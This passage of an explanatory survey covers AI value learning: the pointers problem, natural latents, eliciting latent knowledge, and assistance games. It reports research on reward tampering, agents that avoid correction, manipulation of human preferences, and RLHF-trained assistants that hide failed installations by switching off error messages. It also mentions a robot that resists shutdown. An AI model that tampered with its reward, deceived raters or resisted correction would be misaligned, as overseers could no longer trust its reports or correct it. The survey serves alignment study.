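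But she might not trust her first reaction. She could keep lighting incense in memory of her ancestors, or decide that promises no longer matter. She would want time to think, and perhaps a philosopher's help, before a robot treated either response as her true values.

Demski proposes that the robot pursue the human's values using models that, according to her own beliefs, track the things she cares about. In the case of depression, she pictures a hidden fact about whether a friend is ill. Suppose she thinks her own judgement is right 70% of the time and the robot's 90%. If helping correctly is worth 1 and helping wrongly is worth −1, she should expect 0.8 from the robot's judgement and 0.4 from her own. She can prefer the robot's model without understanding it, just as she can trust a leading psychiatrist's diagnosis without understanding the psychiatrist's research.

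The rule depends on whether she expects the robot's estimate to match the truth, not on whether it matches her own estimate, which the robot could arrange by deceiving her. The rule handles the mass killing fairly well, since she would expect satellite images and records of missing people to be a better guide than a few pictures. It also works for the strangers' happiness, once the robot knows how much she cares about it.

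The rule gives the robot a reason to respect her beliefs as well as her goals. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of cheese and she isn't, she will distrust its plans for the moon even if it has her utility function right. But human beliefs are often bad, and the woman who believes in ghosts may trust a medium more than a physicist. Demski replies that the robot should use the standards of reasoning she would endorse on reflection. This is sensible, but it needs another normative assumption, about what counts as good reflection.

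### Concepts that any good model must contain

Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that they must do so under certain conditions.

Each raffle ticket in a book shows the book's colour and its own random number. Anyone can read the colour from either of two tickets alone, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call *redundancy*. Once someone knows the colour, one ticket gives no further information about the other, a condition known as *mediation*. A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions.

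Suppose Alice thinks about two tickets in terms of their colour, and Bob thinks about which machine printed them. They make the same predictions about the tickets, and Bob's variable, the machine, accounts for everything the tickets have in common. Since the colour is on both tickets, the machine must determine it. Alice can therefore be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, without knowing anything else about how he thinks.

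Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the first ticket itself as his variable, because once he knows it, he learns nothing new about the second by seeing the first again. Alice's concept is a function of this variable only if she can read the concept from the first ticket alone. Bob could also have used the second ticket, so she must be able to read the concept from either ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition.

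The result also holds approximately. Uncertainty here is in bits, where a fair coin flip has 1 bit. If Bob's variable falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, and Alice's falls short of redundancy by up to ε_red bits for each ticket, then

$$H(\text{Alice's variable} \mid \text{Bob's variable}) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\,\varepsilon_{red}$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the coin's bias must determine that result to within about 0.12 bits. Temperature is similarly a natural latent of a gas, because any sizeable part of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, distant parts reveal almost nothing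 more about each other.

A mass killing leaves graves, missing people and refugees, and half of this evidence could be enough to establish that the killing happened. So a robot that predicts such evidence well should have the killing somewhere in its model, even if no picture shows it.

The theorem works less well for depression. Suppose half of a group is depressed, and that 80% of depressed people sleep badly, compared with 30% of the others. Knowing how someone sleeps still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether they are depressed. If tiredness is an equally weak sign, the formula allows 1.62 bits of uncertainty. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, because a yes-or-no question never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty. Using several symptoms on each side would help if together they gave a clearer diagnosis.

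The theorem gives no guarantee for values about ghosts. If the woman expects unhappy ghosts to spoil the harvest and the robot doesn't, they disagree about what they will observe, so the theorem doesn't apply. If she expects ghosts to have no visible effects, no evidence could show whether they are happy, so the redundancy condition fails.

Even when the guarantee holds, someone still has to find the concept inside the robot's model. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth adds that the theory describes what information a model has to carry but gives little detail about how a neural network represents it.

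### Asking the robot what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a way to extract that information by asking questions. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to model the swap, even though the video won't show it.

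Christiano and colleagues suppose that engineers train a second network, called the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The engineers want a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor may record what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator can get from the first description to the second by checking the positions one by one.

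But training may produce a *human simulator* instead. This reporter predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Engineers can train the reporter only on cases where people know what happened, and the two reporters give the same answers in those cases. If people label some cases wrongly, the simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes. In the mass killing example, it would report that all is well whenever the pictures look peaceful.

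The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. A simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's state to pick at random among the situations that fit the video.

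Another proposal was to require similar answers for similar situations. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the picture goes up between two frames, the simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. However, the predictor may store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely alter what is stored, even though it describes a very different situation, so honest answers would change suddenly too.

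The Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples describe what could happen and don't show that real reporters usually turn into human simulators. But the research assumes away part of the pointers problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the human's model and the predictor's both reflect an underlying reality, and that some map between them exists. This is reasonable when the human cares about a diamond but doubtful when they care about a ghost. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that success in straightforward cases would still achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

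### When nothing matches

By 2025 Wentworth was putting more weight on the idea that a goal makes sense only if certain patterns hold in the world. His example is a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens peck one another in a cycle, there is no third place. The farmer could try to get the hens to form an order, or he could return to why he wanted this. Similarly, a robot could ask the woman why her ancestors' happiness mattered to her, and serve that purpose instead.

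Wentworth also argues that a more detailed model doesn't make a pattern disappear. A gas still has a temperature when physicists describe it molecule by molecule. If the symptoms of depression cluster, an AI that understands how they cause one another can still recognise the cluster. This greatly weakens the depression example, although the AI still has to decide how to classify people at the edge of the cluster, and the argument doesn't help with the ghost example.

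### Do neural networks form human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that people and machines already share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings in mind. Researchers have found features inside neural networks that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks, which suggests they represent things in similar ways.

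Direct comparisons give a more mixed picture. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for the categories that early language models had formed, without specifying them in advance. ELMo had a recognisable category for people, and BERT had one for dates. The method could have missed other categories, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

Stronger models pass many tests of understanding, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A student who can explain what a promise is will usually recognise a broken one, so one question can stand in for many. A model might give the same explanation and then make mistakes no person would.

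The theory of natural latents has a similar gap. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the theory because its standard examples are gases, dogs and trees, and rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes working through a fixed list of examples, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, so progress on such a list may be slow.

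Some of these concepts may depend on the kind of mind that uses them. A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggests that love and humour come naturally to humans but perhaps not to AIs. Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* raised a similar worry that an AI could have a good concept of honesty and still not apply it to humans. Few people would call it dishonest to deceive ants with a trap, for example, because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with.

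Many people think that language models have largely solved this problem. A comment on *a case for ai alignment being difficult* argues that the models already represent human values well, as people express them in words, and that training only has to prioritize those concepts. This is convincing for everyday requests, but Wentworth answered a similar argument by imagining an AI whose training rewards it whenever a woman presses a button. She promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may understand exactly what she means by a good design and still give her one whose side effects she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

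## Pointing at the person and not at the signal

The AI that designs a fusion power plant so that a woman will press a button may understand exactly what she wants, but its goal refers to the button. A designer could make the goal refer to the woman in two ways. One is to list the things she wants, such as clean power and tea at four o'clock. The other is to give the AI the goal of getting her whatever she wants, and let it find out what that is.

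Suppose one machine has a list of things a person wants, including tea, and another has the general goal of giving her whatever she wants. Both bring her tea today. If she stops liking tea, the first keeps bringing it, while the second stops once it notices. Demski's commentary on *The Pointers Problem* calls the general goal a *compressed pointer*, a small amount of information that picks out human values without describing them. An attempt to list everything she cares about would be enormous and still have gaps, whereas "whatever this person wants" is four words long. The robot in an assistance game has this kind of goal.

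Those four words are imprecise. "This person" has to refer to the woman, not to a guest or a photograph that the robot's software mistakes for her. "Wants" doesn't specify a time, though the dieter wanted different things on Monday and Friday. It doesn't specify a state of mind either, so it could include what she wants when she is drunk or misinformed, or after the robot has spent an hour persuading her. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of playing an assistance game with a toddler, who may seem to want almost anything depending on how the helper sets up the questions.

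### Altering the source of the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres in their brains, and soon forgot to eat and sleep. By analogy, an AI is *wireheading* when it gets its reward by taking control of whatever produces it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because a known design avoids it.

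Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its programmers meant to give 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock, but they entered the two numbers the wrong way round. The agent can flip either number between 1 and −1 by stepping on a tile. If it visits the user, the user corrects both.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive flips the diamond's number, so that everything is worth 1, and pushes everything into the goal area. It then receives 3 points per step, whereas the programmers would have given it 1 − 2 = −1.

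The remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Write w_t for the numbers stored at step t, and k for the present step. Instead of the left-hand sum, the agent maximises the right-hand one:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; w_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; w_k)$$

Pushing everything in is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step by the present, mistaken numbers, whether or not the agent has flipped anything, and pushing in only the rocks is worth 2. The agent therefore gains nothing by tampering. *Embedded Agency* credits this design to Daniel Dewey, who called such an agent an observation-utility maximiser. An ordinary reward-maximiser will work against every attempt to keep it away from its button, but this design removes that problem.

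The agent is still gathering rocks, however, and it may resist correction. That depends on how it plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| maximises the reward it will receive | flips the diamond's number, gathers everything |
| judges by its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| judges by its current function, and ignores how a correction would change its later actions | passes the user, who corrects it, and gathers diamonds |
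| infers the intended reward, as in an assistance game | goes to the user to learn, gathers diamonds |

Even an agent that judges plans by its current reward function can have a reason to rewrite that function if others can see it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. All of this applies to agents that plan to maximise a reward, and a trained network may or may not do that.

### Altering the person

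A robot that can make either 90 staples or 60 paperclips has a reason to talk a paperclip-lover into preferring staples if its score depends on her preferences at the end of the day. If she starts out valuing a paperclip at 1 and a staple at 0, the robot scores 60 by making paperclips, but 90 by first persuading her to swap those values and then making staples.

In the hard problem of wireheading, the robot alters the human so that her values are easier to satisfy. Judging plans by the robot's current utility function doesn't prevent this, because that function is "whatever she wants" both before and after the change. A plan that makes her want something easier to provide therefore scores well. *Embedded Agency* gives the extreme case of a drug that makes people care only about using the drug, and draws a general lesson: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

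An assistance game has neither problem. The robot never receives its reward, so it has no signal to seize, and θ is fixed before play begins, so no action can change it. Everitt and colleagues observe that such robots cannot tamper with their reward function "by definition".

The robot can still influence the evidence about θ. But if it models the human correctly, it can't expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that she prefers coffee, and that her answer to a question will move this to either 90% or 10%. The two answers must then be equally likely, so its average belief after asking is still 50%. Everitt and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the robot's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, though it could also lead a robot to interrogate her by force.

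This protection fails if the human model leaves out the robot's influence. For example, the robot could hide the paperclip wire and then take the woman's staples as a sign of her tastes. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model has this weakness, because evidence the robot has tampered with may not fit the model.

### Choosing what to learn

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. The child can ask one parent, and knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It asks the mother, which teaches it nothing because it already knew her answer, but lets it choose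 its own goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that the process ends up with. Let h be the complete history of what the agent does and sees, and P(R | h) the probability that the process then gives to the reward function R. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, this average is the same for every policy π:

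$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R\Big]$$

An agent with a riggable process may knowingly accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point, whichever career turns out to count. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, whereas it would get only 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better by both reward functions, with 10 against 9 for the banker's and 1 against 0 for the doctor's.

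Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. It can still manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

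To rule this out, the process has to be *uninfluenceable*, which means the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals such a fact. The assistance game has this property because θ is also a fact that the agent can't affect.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid containing money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is closer to the agent than the mother is, but they counted the mother's answer as correct. Until the agent asks someone, it values each outcome at the average of the two reward functions. They compared this agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

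| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each equally likely to say either | asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

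In the top row, the ordinary agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it knows. In the middle row, it avoids asking because the answer would be unwelcome, much as a household robot might avoid asking whether its owner wants the easy job it has planned.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. However, the method requires designers to decide a great deal in advance. People usually want to be able to correct a robot while it runs, but Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

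### Which self to serve

So far we have considered only how the robot might corrupt the woman's tastes. People's preferences also change for ordinary reasons, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even a personalised assistant fails to account for this when its target is the user's currently inferred preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change during play, so the robot's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The designer has to choose which θ to use when evaluating each moment, because the model doesn't determine this.

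In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob's current self rates each showing at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each showing at 100. If the AI stops showing them, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0 to either version of Bob, and that the AI runs for ten days.

| Who judges each day | Always show them | Never show them |
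|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is that day | 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Letting each day's Bob judge his own day rewards the AI for converting him, even though the rule sounds respectful. The AI loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Letting the final Bob judge is worse, because the AI then ignores even Bob's objection on the first day.

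Demski considers a stricter way of serving the person as she is now, in which the robot judges the whole future by her current values and updates its goal whenever they change. This robot would not convert Bob, because today's Bob is against it. But with the dieter, it would cancel her cake order on Monday and pay extra to have a cake delivered on Friday. If it plans ahead, it also has a reason on Monday to make Friday's order impossible, just as the rock-gathering agent avoided the user. Demski replies that the robot is only as inconsistent as she is, and that nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with herself. That is a fair answer about cake, but it is less reassuring if a chance remark turns Bob into a believer, because the robot will then work to keep him one.

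Serving Bob as he was at the start would have protected him, but only because he started out sceptical. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when he switches the AI on, it keeps showing them to him, and if he happens to stop believing them, it leads him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every month what he wants may not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask for more of the same. Demski adds that a robot loyal to a person's earlier self might stop her later self from shutting it down.

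A robot that ignores a person's later preferences can still have reason to act in ways that change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he will hate it, scoring it at −10 per step. An AI that serves his original preferences makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him forever. It doesn't aim to change his preferences, but they change because he is living the life he first wanted.

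A robot that serves the person as she would be on reflection isn't tied to who she is at any actual moment. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had grown up longer together. It could help the Bob who starts out as a believer, if he would reject conspiracy theories after learning more. But someone has to decide which changes count as reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shift over time and notes that a later answer might express a better-formed view or might come from weighing less of the information. The right response depends on which happened, and that can't be determined from the answers alone. Reflection also doesn't help Derek if he would still choose poetry after long thought, because the robot would follow that choice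 and make him miserable.

Demski describes a stranger way for reflection to fail. Suppose an AI serves the conclusions of an imaginary ideal society, and this society tries to understand the real world by simulating it, including the AI. If the simulated AI could take control of the society's deliberations, it could make the conclusions easy to satisfy. Designers might forbid such a simulation, but Demski is interested in what he calls the very hard problem of wireheading, which is how to be loyal to someone when there is no way to rule out manipulating them. He doubts that this problem has a perfect solution.

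Bob's case seems easy because we disapprove of conspiracy theories. Suppose the AI takes him to choir practice instead. He dreads the first evening (−100), loves every later one (100), and loses interest if he stops going. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now think the AI did him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine which self the AI should serve. The AI already knows every θ and how each one arises, so more data wouldn't help. It needs another normative assumption, this time about which changes in a person are legitimate.

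### Taking away the reason to influence her

A designer who doesn't want to judge which changes are legitimate can try to remove the robot's reason to cause any, for example by making it short-sighted. Suppose Bob judges each day by the preferences he has that day. Converting him then breaks even after two days and yields a net gain only from the third, so an AI that plans one day ahead leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the switch.

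But short-sighted systems can influence people too. Clickbait raises a reader's satisfaction now and lowers her trust in later recommendations, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses a related design, the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever single action a human would most approve of. This agent relies on the human's judgement instead of its own long-range planning, which makes it less capable than a robot that plans for itself. It also still needs a trustworthy model of what the human would approve of.

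*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets the agent plan ahead but changes how it scores its plans. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, and people's preferences are a central example. The agent scores each plan as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action, such as doing nothing. In the paperclip example, the robot would judge 90 staples by the tastes the woman would have had without its persuasion. The staples are then worth 0 and the 60 paperclips 60, so the robot has no reason to persuade her.

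A robot with no reason to change a person's tastes may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on preferences being *stable*, meaning that unintended influence seldom does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to sway them in many directions, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

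The robot's plans can also stop making sense, because it makes them for a world that doesn't exist. Demski imagines Sally, whom the AI serves, sitting next to Ben, who is just as easy to persuade. If the AI plans as though nothing it says can sway Sally, it will expect the same sentence to persuade Ben and leave her unmoved. And if people adopted whatever values the AI suggested, ignoring its influence in this way would leave it serving a mixture of all the values it might have suggested.

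Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. The AI may follow a plan only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. A language course might pass if the person would be glad of it whether or not they came to love the language. Under this rule, Bob's AI could not act at all, and neither could the one that would have taken him to choir practice. Each of the eight rules they compare either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

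Part of the explanation may be that people have preferences about how they change. A woman who hires a piano teacher expects the lessons to change what she enjoys, and that is partly why she pays for them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions assign no value to the change from one θ to another. A robot could ask her in advance which changes she would welcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that an AI that only satisfies expressed preferences can't be distinguished from one that shapes them. Asking in advance would help with this objection, because she would answer before the robot had the influence she was permitting. It would help less if the robot had lived with her for ten years, because it would already have influenced which changes she welcomes.

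## What training actually rewards: human ratings and simulated humans

After deciding which of a person's wishes an assistant should serve, a designer still has to build the assistant. Today she would probably train a neural network, which requires a score for what the network does. She can't measure the person's true payoff, so she uses a stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots, the stand-in comes from people's ratings. In AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, it came from a goal that the researchers chose and a simulated person who pursued it.

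### From an outcome to a rating

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to install some software. She cares whether the software works, but RLHF puts several steps between that outcome and the assistant's training. A rater, who may or may not be the woman, sees a record of what happened, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about the outcome from this record, compares the record with another and picks the one that seems better. Engineers then train a reward model to predict many such choices. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that it does more of what the reward model scores highly.

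The usual formula for the rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If G is the total reward of a record, the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[G(A) - G(B)]\big)}$$

RLHF also has a human model, which is Boltzmann rationality with only two options. Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. With β = 1, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the model scores A higher than B by 1.

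Skalse and colleagues proved that if raters choose this way and see everything that matters, unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

### When the rater sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of the outcome. In the paper's example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the user, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5.

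The assistant can also switch off error messages. A failure then leaves a log that shows only the driver, as if the assistant had stopped there. A hidden failure lowers the user's payoff by 6 instead of 5, because she would rather know about it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The rater then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

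| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA with error messages off | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to switch off the messages. The assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone to learn this, because hiding failures gets a higher score.

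More suspicious raters would remove this incentive but could create another. If the rater is 90% sure that a log with only the driver hides a failure, the rater values that log at −4.4, and the assistant scores best by leaving the messages on. But suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The assistant should then stop after the driver, which is worth 1 to the user. Trying CUDA with the messages on is worth −2.5 to the user, but it scores better than stopping because the log shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

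Lang and colleagues call the hidden failures *deceptive inflation* and the wasteful attempt *overjustification*. They proved that if RLHF and the user's true reward favour different policies, the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these faults, provided that the same outcome always looks the same to the rater. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their examples are tiny, but they cite 2024 experiments in which RLHF with partly informed or hurried raters led to deceptive behaviour.

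A natural remedy is to model the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of these to luck. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation looks the same with the messages on or off, so the ratings can determine only an average value for the two. Every comparison therefore fits a reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with the messages off and a matching penalty for succeeding with them on.

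A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not need this correction. If she knew that it always tried to install CUDA with the messages turned off, she would know that a log showing only the driver meant the CUDA installation had failed. Her ratings would then be right on average, but she would have to keep relearning how the assistant behaves, because it changes throughout training.

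RLHF for chatbots also tends to compare single replies. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this discourages clarifying questions, because a question may look less helpful than an immediate answer even if it would lead to a better result three messages later. They instead trained their assistant on whole tasks.

### A building game with a known answer

Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each position holds one of nine kinds of block or air. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are available at any moment. The reward parameter θ is a complete plan of a house, which the simulated human sees but the assistant doesn't. The plans come from houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked.

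The reward depends on the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure s into the planned house. Both players receive the amount by which their actions reduce it:

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

A correct block therefore earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant is 70% sure that an empty position should hold stone, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If it is only 40% sure, placing stone loses 0.2 on average, so it would do better to wait.

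PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. The shared reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to learn which of the assistant's own actions had helped. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the two players would no longer share a payoff and the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

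AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is. AlphaZero can get the next position and the final result from the rules of the game, but AssistanceZero can't, because the reward depends on a hidden plan and the next state depends on what the human does. Its network therefore also predicts the human's next action and the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house.

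Before each action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one, it picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has seldom tried, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and computes the resulting structure. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans, as the robot in any assistance game does, but it gets the plans' probabilities from a trained network rather than from Bayes' rule.

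The network learned to form this belief from games in which the training program could compare the network's guesses with the actual plan. Laidlaw and colleagues needed examples with known answers, as did Schwarzer and colleagues, who trained on behaviour labelled with the right rewards.

They tested the assistants in 1,000 games with houses that hadn't appeared in training. The simulated human imitated recorded players.

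| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. This removed the explicit calculation of expected reward, but whether the trained network still chose actions by a similar calculation is a separate question.

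### Building the simulated human

An assistant trained this way can only be as good as its simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human partner. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one of them with added randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated real people, based on recordings of 18 games by five players, half of the games played with an experienced helper. The other three combined imitation with search, so they pursued the goal but favoured moves a person might make.

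| Human model | Error in predicting real players | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises reward, with noise | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| maximises reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real players | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. This is evidence against using the Boltzmann model for long tasks, even when the reward function is exactly right. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Imitation with search predicted slightly less well but produced the best assistants overall.

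The human simulated by that model needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. An assistant trained to copy the experienced helper reduced the number only to 241. The researchers didn't test RLHF. RLHF usually involves a single agent, and a rater would struggle to say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. So the experiment shows that assistance games can work on a large problem, but not that they work better than RLHF.

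### Real players with assigned goals

Sixteen people then played the game. Each received one house from the test set and built it once for practice, then four more times in varying order: alone, with the assistant that copied the helper, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the copying assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke a block or two, it broke the rest of the extra blocks.

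During training, the two players shared a payoff exactly as the definition requires. The researchers drew θ from their collection of houses, a program computed the reward from it, and both players received that reward. But both players were programs, so no person's payoff was involved.

With real players, the assistant had to rely on what it had learned from simulated ones. It could infer why a player had broken a block only because real people broke blocks for much the same reasons as simulated players did. The players' own wishes hardly mattered, since they were building a house that someone else had assigned. If a player had preferred a flat roof and built one, the edit distance would have counted her improvement as a series of mistakes.

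Assigning the goal made the experiment possible, because the researchers could check the assistant's guesses against a known answer. It also meant the experiment tested whether an assistant can infer a plan from someone who is following it. But people who want a house of their own seldom have a complete plan in mind, and may change the plan they do have when they see the walls go up.

### One move instead of millions

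AssistanceZero needed a lot of simulated play. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in some small assistance games, the robot can work out the best strategy immediately, because a single human move reveals the goal.

Their robot, like Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, assumes that the human chose her move knowing how a literal robot would respond. It chooses its reply as if no uncertainty will remain after this step.

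In their block-building example, two blocks already stand in a stack and two more are needed. A wide shape needs both of them beside the stack, while a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Someone working alone on the tall shape could start with either block. If the robot starts with a belief b in the wide shape and sees a block go beside the stack, a literal reading raises that belief to at most

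$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

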